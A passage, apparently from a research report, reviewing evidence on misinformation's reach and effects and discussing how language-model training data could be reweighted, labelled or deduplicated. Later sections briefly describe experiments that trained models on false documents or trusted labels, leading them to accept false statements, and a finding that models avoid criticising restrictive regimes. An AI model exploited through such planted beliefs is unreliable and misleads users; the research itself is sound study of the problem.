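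Researchers have also argued about whether corrections backfire and whether "inoculating" people against falsehoods works outside the laboratory. The evidence is much stronger on some of these questions than on others, so a model that answered "experts disagree" every time would sometimes be wrong.

### How much misinformation do people see?

Budak and colleagues collect several estimates of exposure, and all of them are low.

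| What the study measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Americans' visits to news sites that went to 490 untrustworthy sites, around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| Web traffic to untrustworthy sites in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% |
| Political links seen on Twitter that led to untrustworthy sites, 2016 campaign | 6.7% |
| Fake news sites' share of Americans' media diet, including television | 0.1% |

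The percentages differ partly because the studies divide by different totals. The last percentage appears to come from a 2020 paper. A feature published by the Pulitzer Center gives that paper's figure as 0.15%, which is also tiny.

Most people see even less than these averages suggest. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious sites. If 1,000 users had seen a total of 1,000 such links, ten of them would have seen 800, and the other 990 would have seen the remaining 200, or about one link for every five people.

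A correct figure can mislead when given without a total for comparison. Facebook estimated that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. A chatbot could accurately give either figure alone, and the user would get a very different impression depending on which one it gave.

*Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) responded that misinformation is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition. Most of the studies in the table count visits or links to websites known for publishing falsehoods. As Budak and colleagues acknowledge, this method can overstate exposure, because such sites also publish accurate articles. It also misses misleading stories in respectable newspapers.

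In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline reporting that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that officials were investigating. The headline was true, but it implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, and there was no evidence of that at the time.

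Such stories may matter more than outright fakes. Allen (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, described a study of 13,206 vaccine-related links and about 233 million American Facebook users. The researchers estimated how much each link lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, using experiments with 18,725 participants and a model that extended the results to the remaining links. They then combined these estimates with the links' audiences:

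total impact = average effect per view × number of views.

Unflagged content that encouraged scepticism had 46 times the total impact of misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. It was less persuasive per view, but far more people saw it.

Both sides can cite this result. A press release from MIT Sloan (2024) contrasts misleading stories from mainstream outlets with "outright misinformation", which suggests that misinformation did little damage. Van der Linden and colleagues define misinformation as information that is demonstrably false or otherwise misleading. By that definition the mainstream stories were misinformation, so misinformation did most of the damage. A model trained on both descriptions could learn opposite claims from the same study.

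### Does it change what people do?

In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) make the best-known case that the threat is overstated. They argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and that clicking on or sharing a story does not show that someone believes it. They also think people are more often uninformed than misinformed, and that surveys exaggerate how many hold false beliefs.

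The research on Russian trolls supports them. According to Budak and colleagues, researchers could not detect that seeing more of the trolls' material on Twitter changed Americans' political attitudes or voting behaviour. Budak and colleagues still think misinformation can do harm. They point to evidence linking social media to hate crimes, want platforms to focus on the small groups that consume the most extreme material, and expect the problem to be worse outside the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to content from outside the United States.

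On the other side, Ecker and colleagues conclude that misinformation does affect important beliefs and behaviours. The review by van der Linden and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that article, shows how the evidence weakens as researchers move from beliefs to actions:

- **Beliefs:** the effects of misinformation are typically very large.
- **Attitudes:** the effects are modest.
- **Intentions:** the average effect is small.
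- **Behaviour:** few studies measure it directly.

In one trial, British and American participants read five social media posts containing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The share who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated fell by about six percentage points in each country. In a country with 50 million adults, that would be three million people. But the researchers asked about intentions soon after people read the posts, and some who became less certain may have got vaccinated anyway.

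Evidence on behaviour itself is harder to interpret. A study of 166 countries found that where foreign disinformation was one point more common on a five-point scale, average vaccination rates fell by about two percentage points from one year to the next. Something else, such as political instability, could have caused both. A study in Italy is more convincing because it used differences in media coverage that resembled an experiment. It found that coverage of the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism reduced childhood vaccination. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) also cites an experiment in which climate misinformation made people less likely to sign a petition.

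These results show that misinformation can affect behaviour. They don't show that it decides elections, which would require evidence about a whole population over months. Budak and colleagues think that social media's total effect on society, like television's, probably can't be determined. A good chatbot answer would therefore specify the behaviour and the size of the effect before describing the disagreement.

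### Do corrections backfire?

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published an experiment in which students read a news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some also read a correction. About a third of the conservatives who read no correction believed Iraq had possessed the weapons, compared with nearly two thirds of those who read one. This "backfire effect" became famous, although the experiment had only 130 participants.

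Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. They reported in 2019 that none of the corrections backfired, even on issues where Nyhan and Reifler's theory predicted it was most likely. Van der Linden and colleagues now describe backfire effects as "fairly rare", and Nyhan has also concluded that they don't explain why false beliefs persist. Nyhan co-wrote the *Nature* article arguing that people misunderstand the harms of misinformation, so researchers who disagree about the size of the threat can still agree about backfire effects.

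Corrections have other weaknesses. They usually leave some of the false belief in place, and their effect fades as people forget them, although one study still found a partial effect after two years. Many people who believe a falsehood never see the correction. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The interventions reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. This is a real harm, but it differs from strengthening the original false belief.

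Later evidence has largely overturned the finding that correcting falsehoods usually backfires. A chatbot would mislead users if it repeated that finding as a reason not to correct falsehoods, or if it described researchers as evenly split on it.

### Does inoculation last outside the laboratory?

Psychological inoculation is modelled on vaccination. A short text, video or game warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. Some versions deal with a single false claim, while others teach people to recognise general techniques, such as emotional manipulation.

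The best-known field test used YouTube ads. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that people who saw a short inoculation video were about five percentage points better at identifying a manipulation technique when asked within about a day. In *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy. Here's how we can fight back*, Lewandowsky and Cook describe a later campaign that showed videos to 38 million people in Eastern Europe and, they say, "frequently improved" people's ability to recognise misleading rhetoric about Ukrainian refugees.

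The effects last for at least a week in follow-up studies, and for three months or more if people get reminders. But van der Linden and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the method, acknowledge that there are few field studies besides the YouTube one and that none tests whether people share less misinformation.

Critics also dispute the laboratory results. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games and concluded that players mostly became more suspicious of all headlines, true or false. Suppose players rated true headlines 70 out of 100 for reliability and false ones 50 before a game, and 60 and 40 afterwards. They would trust false headlines less but be no better at telling them from true ones, because the gap would still be 20 points. But van der Linden and colleagues cite a newer meta-analysis in which inoculation improved people's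 ability to tell true from false. On current evidence, inoculation probably helps for a while, but its effect on everyday behaviour is unknown.

Other researchers describe the evidence more confidently. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) write in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* that inoculation games have shown "durable real-world effects at scale". They cite work by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, whose consensus statement with colleagues is much more cautious about field evidence. A model trained on both papers could reproduce either account.

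### How far do experts disagree?

A good way to judge whether a model exaggerates agreement among researchers is to compare its answers with a survey of them. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023) asked 150 academics who study misinformation whether they agreed with a series of statements. They answered in December 2022 and January 2023.

| Statement | Experts who agreed |
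|---|---|
| Partisanship is a key reason why people share misinformation | 96% |
| Social media platforms have made the problem worse | 79% |
| People see more opposing views online than offline | 65% |
| Falsehoods generally spread faster than the truth on social media | 53% |
| People sincerely believe the misinformation they say they believe in surveys | 47% |
| Misinformation played a decisive role in the 2016 US election | 40% |
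| Belief in misinformation and conspiracy theories is higher than ten years ago | 32% |

On the 2016 election, 39% disagreed, so the field as a whole was almost evenly split, but opinion differed sharply by discipline. Among psychologists, 54% agreed and 26% disagreed, while among political scientists, 14% agreed and 73% disagreed. This might be partly because psychologists often study how false claims affect individuals, while political scientists have found for decades that campaigns change few votes. The survey could not establish whether different definitions of misinformation explained the gap.

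Experts also disagreed about how to define misinformation. The most popular definition, "false and misleading information", got 43% of the vote, and another 30% wanted to add that people spread it unintentionally. Psychologists were twice as likely as political scientists to count propaganda as misinformation (72% compared with 36%).

Expert opinion is not the same as evidence. Fewer than half of the experts thought that lack of education was a reason people believe misinformation, yet van der Linden and colleagues report that more educated people are less likely to endorse it. Both could be right if education matters less than partisanship, but a model's answer that included the education finding would not be wrong just because most experts left it out.

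Newer surveys ask different questions, so they can't show whether opinion on these claims has changed. Loth and colleagues surveyed 54 people working on AI-generated disinformation, only about 12% of those invited. Many were AI developers or researchers. While 30% chose government regulation as the most effective remedy, 15% called it the least effective. For media literacy, the figures were 26% and 24%. Yet most respondents rated every remedy as useful, so they disagreed mainly about priorities. *On the same page?* (2026) covers almost a hundred academics, fact-checkers and journalists in Europe, who broadly agreed about the risks of AI-generated disinformation for democracy and journalism.

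The Zurich-based International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) runs a larger survey each year. In IPIE's *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025), 72% of 438 researchers from 76 countries expected the information environment to get worse, up from 54% in 2023. In IPIE's 2026 survey of 470 experts, three in four expected this. Sacha Altay, who co-wrote *Misinformation on Misinformation*, co-edited the 2025 report. An expert could, without contradiction, think people see little misinformation and still worry about censorship, media ownership or powerful platforms.

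### How a survey of worries becomes a fact

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* is one of the most quoted institutional reports on misinformation. Its 2024 edition ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks over the next two years, as did the 2025 edition. For the 2024 report, about 1,490 people from business, government, universities and other organisations rated the likely severity of a list of risks on a scale from 1 to 7. Probably few of them were specialists in misinformation. The ranking is a useful record of what well-connected people were worried about, but it doesn't measure how much misinformation there is or what it does.

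The same respondents put misinformation fifth over a ten-year period. Someone writing an introduction to a thesis has little reason to mention this, because the first place makes a better case for the topic. The claim could then change a little each time a student takes it from another student's introduction, as in these invented examples:

1. "Respondents to a World Economic Forum survey rated misinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years."
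2. "The World Economic Forum ranks misinformation as the top short-term global risk."
3. "Misinformation is the greatest threat facing the world today (World Economic Forum, 2024)."

The first sentence is accurate, the second leaves out the survey, and the third presents a shared worry as a fact. An examiner might not object to the third, because it is only background and the student's experiment doesn't depend on it, but a model trains on the background too. In the bushfire experiment described earlier, the wording of the training passages determined how the model described the event. A corpus in which the third version is common could therefore teach a model to state the claim without the qualification.

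Institutional reports disagree about how serious a problem misinformation is. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Information Integrity* (2026) warns that AI and other changes are increasing the "scale and complexity of manipulation". *Misleading panic over misinformation*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, calls the prevalence and impact of online misinformation "vastly misunderstood and overstated". Budak and colleagues take a similar view of exposure, but their article also explains why the evidence may not apply outside the West. The mix of views in these reports also depends on who is free to write them. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024) notes that some academic institutions in the United States closed after lawsuits over their misinformation research.

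Journal articles can alter a claim too. Van der Linden and colleagues write that the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor was the most shared story on Facebook in early 2021, but Facebook's report listed it as the most viewed link, with nearly 54 million views in the United States. Budak and colleagues warn against confusing views with shares, because people share different material from what they read.

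That article is also hard to classify as grey literature or journal research. The American Psychological Association issued the consensus statement as a report in 2023, and its journal *American Psychologist* published it in 2025. A developer who gave journal articles more weight than institutional reports would have to decide which version to count.

### What models do with research findings

Research on how models summarise science suggests that they may overgeneralise the findings of misinformation studies. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the original, such as "the treatment works" when the researchers had written only that it worked in the patients they studied. They also counted changes from past to present tense and descriptions turned into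 advice. Most of the models overgeneralised, and DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so at rates of 26% to 73%.

The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made such generalisations more likely. The texts were mostly medical. Models released since may do better, although among those tested, the newer ones tended to do worse.

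Overgeneralisation would be a serious fault in an answer about misinformation, because much of the disagreement is about scope. The trial with five social media posts supports the statement "false posts reduced some people's stated intention to get vaccinated". A model that shortened this to "misinformation reduces vaccination" would be treating an intention as a behaviour and one experiment as a general rule. It could also overgeneralise in the other direction from the studies of exposure, by turning "most Americans saw few links to untrustworthy sites in 2016" into "misinformation is rare".

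Models may also favour the best-known studies. Andres Algaba and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers and checked about 275,000 suggestions. The model favoured highly cited papers more strongly than human authors did. In research on corrections, this bias would favour Nyhan and Reifler's original study over Wood and Porter's larger one, which has far fewer citations. It would rarely favour a thesis, because few theses are highly cited. But the test covered only suggested references, and a model's answers can reflect a newer finding without naming the paper.

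The ConflictScore experiments described earlier suggest that models also leave out disagreement when it appears in the documents they are given. A chatbot given both *Nature* articles might therefore present only one side, although the experiments did not include questions about misinformation research.

Models can also treat political questions differently from scientific ones. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. The Board, which reviews moderation decisions for Meta, leaves open whether the developers intended this. Questions about misinformation and elections involve both science and politics, so a model's answer could reflect political caution as much as knowledge of the research.

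### A small audit

An audit of one model could start with 20 claims, each worded ten ways. Eight would be contested, such as the one about the 2016 election. Eight would be claims on which most experts agree, such as the importance of partisanship. Four would be claims that experiments have largely settled, including whether corrections usually backfire. Without the claims that have broad agreement, a model that always answered "researchers are divided" would get a perfect score.

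*Materials appendix for "A survey of expert views on misinformation"* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023) contains the survey's exact questions, which would supply one wording for many of the claims. The other nine wordings should include neutral questions, questions that assume the claim is true and questions that assume it is false. Web search should be off, so that the models' answers reflect their training.

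The auditors would ask about each claim in two ways:

1. **A direct question.** "Did misinformation decide the 2016 US election?" Two people who don't know which model wrote the answer then record whether it supports the claim, rejects it or describes a disagreement.
2. **A question about experts.** "What percentage of misinformation researchers would agree, disagree or choose neither?"

Running every question five times would give 20 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 answers. Each run would start a new conversation so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

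Direct questions show whether the model takes sides where experts don't. The questions about experts allow a numerical comparison. If the model's average estimates are A, N and D for agree, neither and disagree, and the survey's figures are a, n and d, the distance between them is

distance = ½ × (|A − a| + |N − n| + |D − d|).

A distance of 0 means that the two match, and 100 that they don't overlap at all. Suppose a model estimates that 50% of experts agree that misinformation was decisive in 2016, 25% disagree and 25% neither agree nor disagree. The model's estimates in this example are invented, but the expert figures come from the 2023 survey.

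| Experts used for comparison | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 40% | 21% | 39% | 14 |
| Psychologists | 54% | 20% | 26% | 5 |
| Political scientists | 14% | 13% | 73% | 48 |

The model looks accurate when compared with the psychologists' opinions but badly wrong when compared with the political scientists'. The auditors would have to decide in advance whose opinion counts. Political scientists have more relevant expertise on a claim about an election, but psychologists may have more to contribute on why people believe false claims. Reporting how far the model's answers are from each group's opinions would be fairer than choosing one group.

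Small differences from the survey's figures mean little. With 150 experts, the margin of error on a figure of 40% is about eight percentage points even if they are a random sample of the field, and these experts were mostly from richer countries. The margin is wider for a single discipline. The survey is also nearly four years old, so opinion may have changed.

Another problem with using a published survey is that the model may have trained on it. A model could recall that 40% of experts agreed and still answer a direct question by stating that misinformation decided the election. That gap would be interesting in itself, because it would show that the model could reproduce the disagreement but left it out of its direct answer. To test whether a model can judge the state of a field without having seen the answer, the auditors would need to survey experts again and run the audit before publishing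 the new results.

A model that agrees with each question's wording can look balanced on average, so the auditors should report the results for each type of wording separately. They should also count how often a single answer describes the disagreement, because a user who asks one question sees only that answer.

### Would a mismatch show that theses were to blame?

Suppose the audit found that a model greatly overestimated how many researchers think misinformation decided the 2016 election. Student theses could have contributed if many of them open with alarming claims about democracy, but several other sources could have produced the same error.

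News coverage is an obvious place the model could have learned the claim. Budak and colleagues quote prominent articles that blame social media for polarisation and distrust, and note that Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Newspapers published a huge amount about Russian interference after 2016, which other websites copied and discussed. Wikipedia is a smaller source, but many other sites reuse its summaries of disputes. The model could also have learned the claim from institutional reports, journal articles or the psychologists' papers.

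Post-training could change the answer again. A developer who rewards cautious answers about elections might teach a model to describe a dispute as balanced even when most political scientists are on one side. Training examples written by people who accept the usual news account could have the opposite effect. For an open model such as Olmo 3, the auditors could run the same test before and after post-training. If the error appeared only afterwards, theses in the pretraining data would be an unlikely cause.

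The direction of the error would not identify its source either. Doctoral theses tend to report smaller effects than journal articles, which might make a model's answers more sceptical about the effects of misinformation. Their introductions and literature reviews might make the answers more alarmist. Theses could therefore have had some influence whether an audit found too much alarm, too much scepticism or neither.

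The auditors could separate the sources by counting how often each type of document in an open corpus supports each claim, then checking which counts best predict the model's errors. Twenty claims are too few for this. Even with a single type of document, the correlation would have to be at least 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. Separating the effects of several types would be harder still, because theses cite journals and reports, and journalists write about all three. The counts would be more informative if the auditors chose claims on which theses and news stories clearly differ, but only comparing models trained with and without the theses could show that the theses caused the errors.

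## Could training text be reweighted or labelled by its standing?

Developers have to decide how much weight to give theses in training, whether or not anyone has shown that theses cause a model's errors. Leaving every source at its natural size is also a choice, and it favours people who write long documents. Developers already change the balance between sources, mostly to raise test scores. They could use similar tools to make training reflect how much researchers rely on a document, but some obvious ways of doing this would make the evidence in the corpus worse.

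### Changing a source's share

If source i has nᵢ tokens and the developer gives it a weight wᵢ, its new share of training is

share of source i = wᵢnᵢ / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …).

When all the weights are equal, each source keeps its natural share. The Turkish corpus described earlier makes a good example, because Uludoğan and colleagues gave theses and articles 35% of training between them. Suppose a developer keeps the 35% but wants the average thesis to count as much as the average article. The average thesis is 6.02 times as long, so theses get a weight of 1 and articles a weight of 6.02. The theses' share is then

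35% × 15.24 / (15.24 + 6.02 × 1.78) ≈ 20.6%,

and articles get the other 14.4%.

| Rule for dividing the 35% | Theses | Articles | Average readings of each article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per token | 31.3% | 3.7% | 0.9 |
| The weights used for TURNA | 25% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Equal weight per document | 20.6% | 14.4% | 3.5 |
| Each article counts as two theses | 14.5% | 20.5% | 4.9 |

When every document has equal weight, theses keep the larger share because there are more of them. The last column shows a practical limit. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a model could train on the same text up to four times with little harm. With a limit of four readings, the available Turkish articles could fill at most 4 × 1.78 / 42.7 = 16.7% of this training run, so a developer who kept the 35% could give an article at most about 1.3 times the weight of a thesis.

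Giving every document equal weight is the easiest of these rules to defend, because it removes the advantage of length without judging quality. But a short bachelor's thesis would count as much as a long doctoral one, and a doctoral student who split a thesis into four articles would quadruple its weight.

### Penalising theses

A developer who distrusts student work might give theses less weight than articles, or leave them out. The invented studies of warning labels from earlier show what could go wrong. The three journal articles had 800 participants and an average effect of 0.35, while the two theses had 400 participants and an average effect of 0.05. If the theses get a weight of w and the articles a weight of 1, the pooled effect is

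(800 × 0.35 + w × 400 × 0.05) / (800 + w × 400).

The estimate is 0.25 when w is 1, 0.29 when w is 0.5 and 0.35 when w is 0. The penalty brings the journals' publication bias into the estimate. A language model doesn't average effect sizes like this, but it tends to learn the more common version of a claim, so penalizing documents that report small effects could also lead it to report larger ones.

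In the dispute over self-control described earlier, a developer who had penalised student work before the large replication projects would have given less weight to the evidence that turned out to be more accurate.

Cutting theses would also remove their literature reviews, which mostly repeat findings published in journals, and so might make a model less confident in those findings. The net effect depends on how much of a typical thesis is review and how much is new, so penalizing theses would not necessarily make a model more accurate.

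A penalty on theses would also harm some languages more than others. Theses supply more than a third of the text collected for TURNA and the Slovene SloT5 models, but only a tiny part of Olmo 3's mostly English mix. The penalty would make little difference to an English model, but developers working in smaller languages would lose much of their best formal writing. Many local subjects, such as a regional dialect or one country's school reforms, may have hardly any other literature in the language.

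### How developers choose weights now

Ettinger and colleagues chose Olmo 3's weights with the small trial models mentioned earlier, not by judging its sources. Chen and colleagues, who developed the method for Olmo 3, describe the version they recommend:

1. **Train the trial models.** For m sources, train at least 3(m + 1) models, each on a different mixture. Theirs had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each.
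2. **Predict the scores.** For each test, fit a curve that predicts the loss from the mixture: predicted loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the sources' shares and the other letters are numbers estimated from the trial models.
3. **Choose the mixture.** Find the shares that minimise the average predicted loss plus 0.05 × D, where D measures how far the mixture is from the natural shares. No source may exceed the limit on repetition.

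The loss here is the number of bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answer. It falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability, so it can show small improvements in models too weak to answer correctly.

The method penalises D because its predictions contain errors. Without the penalty, it found mixtures with a lower predicted loss, but larger models trained on them did worse. Very small trial models are also less reliable for ranking mixtures. Rankings from models with 30 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.90 with rankings from models with a billion, compared with 0.73 for models with 1 million.

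The method works well for its purpose. With 64 groups of documents, a mixture chosen in this way improved a billion-parameter model's performance by 12% over a mixture that kept the groups in their natural proportions. In the Olmo 3 trials on web text, the average result improved, although results on 13 of the 54 tests got worse.

A source can get a high weight without being good. When Chen and colleagues limited each group of web pages to two readings, literature got a larger share than under looser limits, apparently because pages on more useful subjects had run out. Olmo 3's PDFs had weights for 24 topics but none for types of document, so a thesis and a journal article about vaccines would have been in the same group.

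Olmo 3's treatment of web pages comes closer to weighting by quality. The team scored pages by their resemblance to helpful answers and repeated the best ones, using a curve that sets how many times pages of each rank appear in training. The team found that repeating the top 5% of pages worked better than using the top quarter once. A developer could use the same curve with a score for scholarly standing, but that score would be hard to produce.

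Choosing training text by test score can raise or lower the share of academic writing, depending on the test. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, one of which is academic writing. They then trained 512 trial models to find the best mixture for each of two tests. The mixture for MMLU, which tests knowledge of many school and university subjects, had more academic writing and more pages from question-and-answer forums. The mixture for HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, had far more tutorials and more pages on hobbies and fashion.

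A training mixture designed for both tests raised a billion-parameter model's average on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6. Designing it didn't require anyone to decide whether academic writing was more reliable than a tutorial. Developers who want the weights for each kind of text to reflect reliability need a test that rewards it.

### A score for contested claims

Tests such as MMLU have one correct answer per question, which contested claims lack. One way to score a model on these claims is to compare its estimates of how many experts agree, choose neither or disagree with a survey, as in the audit above:

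loss = −(a log₂ A + n log₂ N + d log₂ D).

The small letters are the survey's shares and the capitals are the model's estimates. The loss is lowest when the two match. This loss suits the mixing method better than the audit's distance because it changes smoothly and heavily penalises a model whose estimate for a common view is close to zero.

The next table uses two results from the 2023 survey of misinformation experts. Of the experts, 40% agreed that misinformation decided the 2016 US election, 39% disagreed and 21% chose neither. On the second question, 96% agreed that partisanship is a key reason people share misinformation, and the example assumes that the rest split evenly.

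| Model's estimates (invented) | Loss on the election | Loss on partisanship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the survey | 1.53 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| One third for every answer | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 90% agree with every claim, 5% neither, 5% disagree | 2.65 | 0.32 | 1.49 |

When tested only on the election, a model that always splits its estimate three ways does almost as well as one that has learned the survey results. Adding a claim on which experts agree, as in the audit, reveals the difference between them.

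Matching a survey would still be too narrow a goal. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that a test of source choice present the same question with a genuine update, with a plausible false update, and with too little evidence to decide. The test's designers should record in advance which source ought to prevail, and vary a source's authority separately from how persuasively it is written. A model would then gain credit for changing its answer when it should and lose credit for changing it when it shouldn't. Without that penalty, a developer could mistake a more gullible model for a better one.

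Direct questions are also a poor guide to how a model uses what it has learned. When Tian and Rizoiu asked eight models directly about the false capitals they had learned, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In the game described earlier, training on falsehoods raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on matching true text. A score for contested claims should include tasks such as drafting a policy briefing, where a model has to use a finding and may leave out the uncertainty about it.

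The size of the trial models is another obstacle. A model with 30 million parameters learns too little about misinformation research to be useful for comparing mixtures, so the trial models would probably need a billion parameters or more. If a developer treats theses, articles, preprints, institutional reports and everything else as five sources, the rule of 3(m + 1) calls for 18 models. At the earlier estimate of 800 H100 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they would take 14,400 hours, less than Tice and colleagues used for one of their models. A large company could afford the computing. Surveying experts on hundreds of contested claims would take longer, and a company that optimised its model to match the surveys would be teaching it the majority view of whoever replied.

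### Labelling a document with its source

A developer can label each training document with its source instead of changing how much of each source goes into the training data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", at the top of every document but did not train the model to predict it. They left the labels out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

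Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of text, which was labelled except in the final stage of training. It averaged 56.7 on ten tests. The same model trained without labels averaged 55.7, and reached 56.7 only with 240 billion tokens. A model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 when the tests had no labels. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but found gains in models of four sizes and with three collections of web text.

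The labels also affected the model's answers after training. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when a trivia website's address appeared above the question, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. This suggests that a model trained with labels such as "doctoral thesis" and "systematic review" might answer differently when the prompt begins with the second label. Nobody knows whether the answers would be better or would only sound more like a systematic review.

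When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average was still 56.7. The model therefore needed only information about which documents belonged together, not about the reputation of sites such as Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that it may have learned which groups were useful, or may just have organised its knowledge better, but their experiments don't show which.

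Labels for standing might be too coarse to speed up training. Using only the end of the web address, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but labels for educational quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference to the speed of learning. "Master's thesis" is a format label, and a three-level reliability rating is a kind of quality score. These results come from general tests, though, and a label that doesn't speed up training could still change which side of a dispute a model's answers favour.

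Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with artificial languages in which training on labelled text made models worse at some tasks. The models had more trouble inferring the kind of text from a short passage alone. A single unlabelled question from a user likewise gives a model little context.

### Would a model learn to trust a label?

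The best evidence that labelling training text by its standing might work comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose models learned more from new statements when they carried a label that had proved reliable. Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and statements about which of 4,000 famous people was behind each invented alias.

The researchers then made the labels wrong some of the time. The model ignored labels that were right half the time, and relied on them more as they became more reliable. At 95% reliability, it relied on the label more than on whether a statement agreed with the other training data, so it tended to accept false statements that carried the trusted label.

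This finding is worrying for labels of scholarly standing. If journal articles agree with the rest of a corpus somewhat more often than theses do, and every document is labelled, the model could give too much weight to a bad article because of its label and learn less from a good thesis. However, the effect was small, and the researchers used toy data. The effect also weakened as they trained on more examples at a time, although the models then learned less in general.

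Larger experiments give less reason to think labels would help much. As described earlier, Slocum and colleagues changed how credible their false documents seemed, and even declared them false, but this had little effect on whether the model believed plausible claims. They also put a short marker at the top of each false document and, like Gao and colleagues, did not train the model to predict it. Together with some ordinary web text, the marker made the model less likely to mention the false fact when answering loosely related questions, but the model still believed the fact when asked about it. A label may therefore affect when a model mentions a claim more than whether it accepts the claim.

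A more modest aim is to have the model name its sources so that readers can judge them. In earlier work, Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each training document so that a model could cite it later without a search. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) points out that this work used only artificial text, and aims to train models to cite real documents from memory. This is harder than searching for a source because the model has to learn a document's content, remember which document it came from, and connect the two when it answers. If this worked reliably, a chatbot could attribute a claim about label fatigue to a single master's thesis, and the developer would not have to decide how much weight the thesis deserved.

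If a label raises a document's influence, people have a reason to fake that label, much as the inventor of bixonimania made up a university. A developer would need to take labels from library records or journal databases, since anyone can type "peer reviewed" at the top of a PDF.

### Counting a repeated claim once

Developers already remove repeated text. For Olmo 3's web pages, Ettinger and colleagues deleted exact copies, near-copies and any repeated string of at least 500 bytes, which reduced 38.7 billion pages to 9.7 billion. These methods would not remove two hundred students' descriptions of the same experiment if each student used their own words.

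A developer could instead try to give repeated claims less weight. Software would pick out sentences that report a finding, follow their citations back to the original study, and group the passages that rest on that study. It would also have to recognise that a thesis, a preprint and an article by the same student may describe one experiment. The training program would then multiply the loss on each passage by a weight that gets smaller as its group gets larger. Applying the weights is technically easy, since Gao and colleagues in effect gave a label a weight of zero when they left it out of training.

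Suppose 200 passages describe a famous experiment and two describe a student's own result.

| Weight of each passage in a group of k | Famous experiment | Student's result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 200 | 2 | 100 to 1 |
| 1/√k | 14.1 | 1.4 | 10 to 1 |
| 1/k | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Weighting by 1/k treats every study as equal, which is hardly better than treating every passage as equal. The famous experiment may have had a hundred times as many participants, and researchers may have repeated it because they checked it and found it convincing. Ettinger and colleagues note that even the number of copies of a web page is a sign of quality, though a weak one. The square root is a compromise with no theory behind it, and a developer could just as well choose the cube root.

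The scheme must keep independent replications separate, or it would discard the best evidence. The software therefore has to tell whether a paper replicated a finding or only cited it, which is difficult when the writing is careless. Many students also cite a textbook or a review when they mean an experiment, and some write "research shows" and cite nothing.

The scheme could reduce what a model learns, because models learn a fact well only through repetition and varied wording. If the famous experiment counts only once, a model may fail to learn it and still not learn the student's result. A developer could avoid this by keeping the field's total weight constant, so that repeating one study less means repeating others more. At answer time, when a system has only a handful of documents to compare, the extra training tested by Schuster and colleagues is a simpler way to handle repetition.

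Tracing claims to their sources would be useful even if developers did not reweight the training text. They could compare each passage with the study it cites and find where "reduced intended sharing in an online survey" has become "reduces sharing". They could then correct those sentences without reducing anyone's influence.

### Judging the methods

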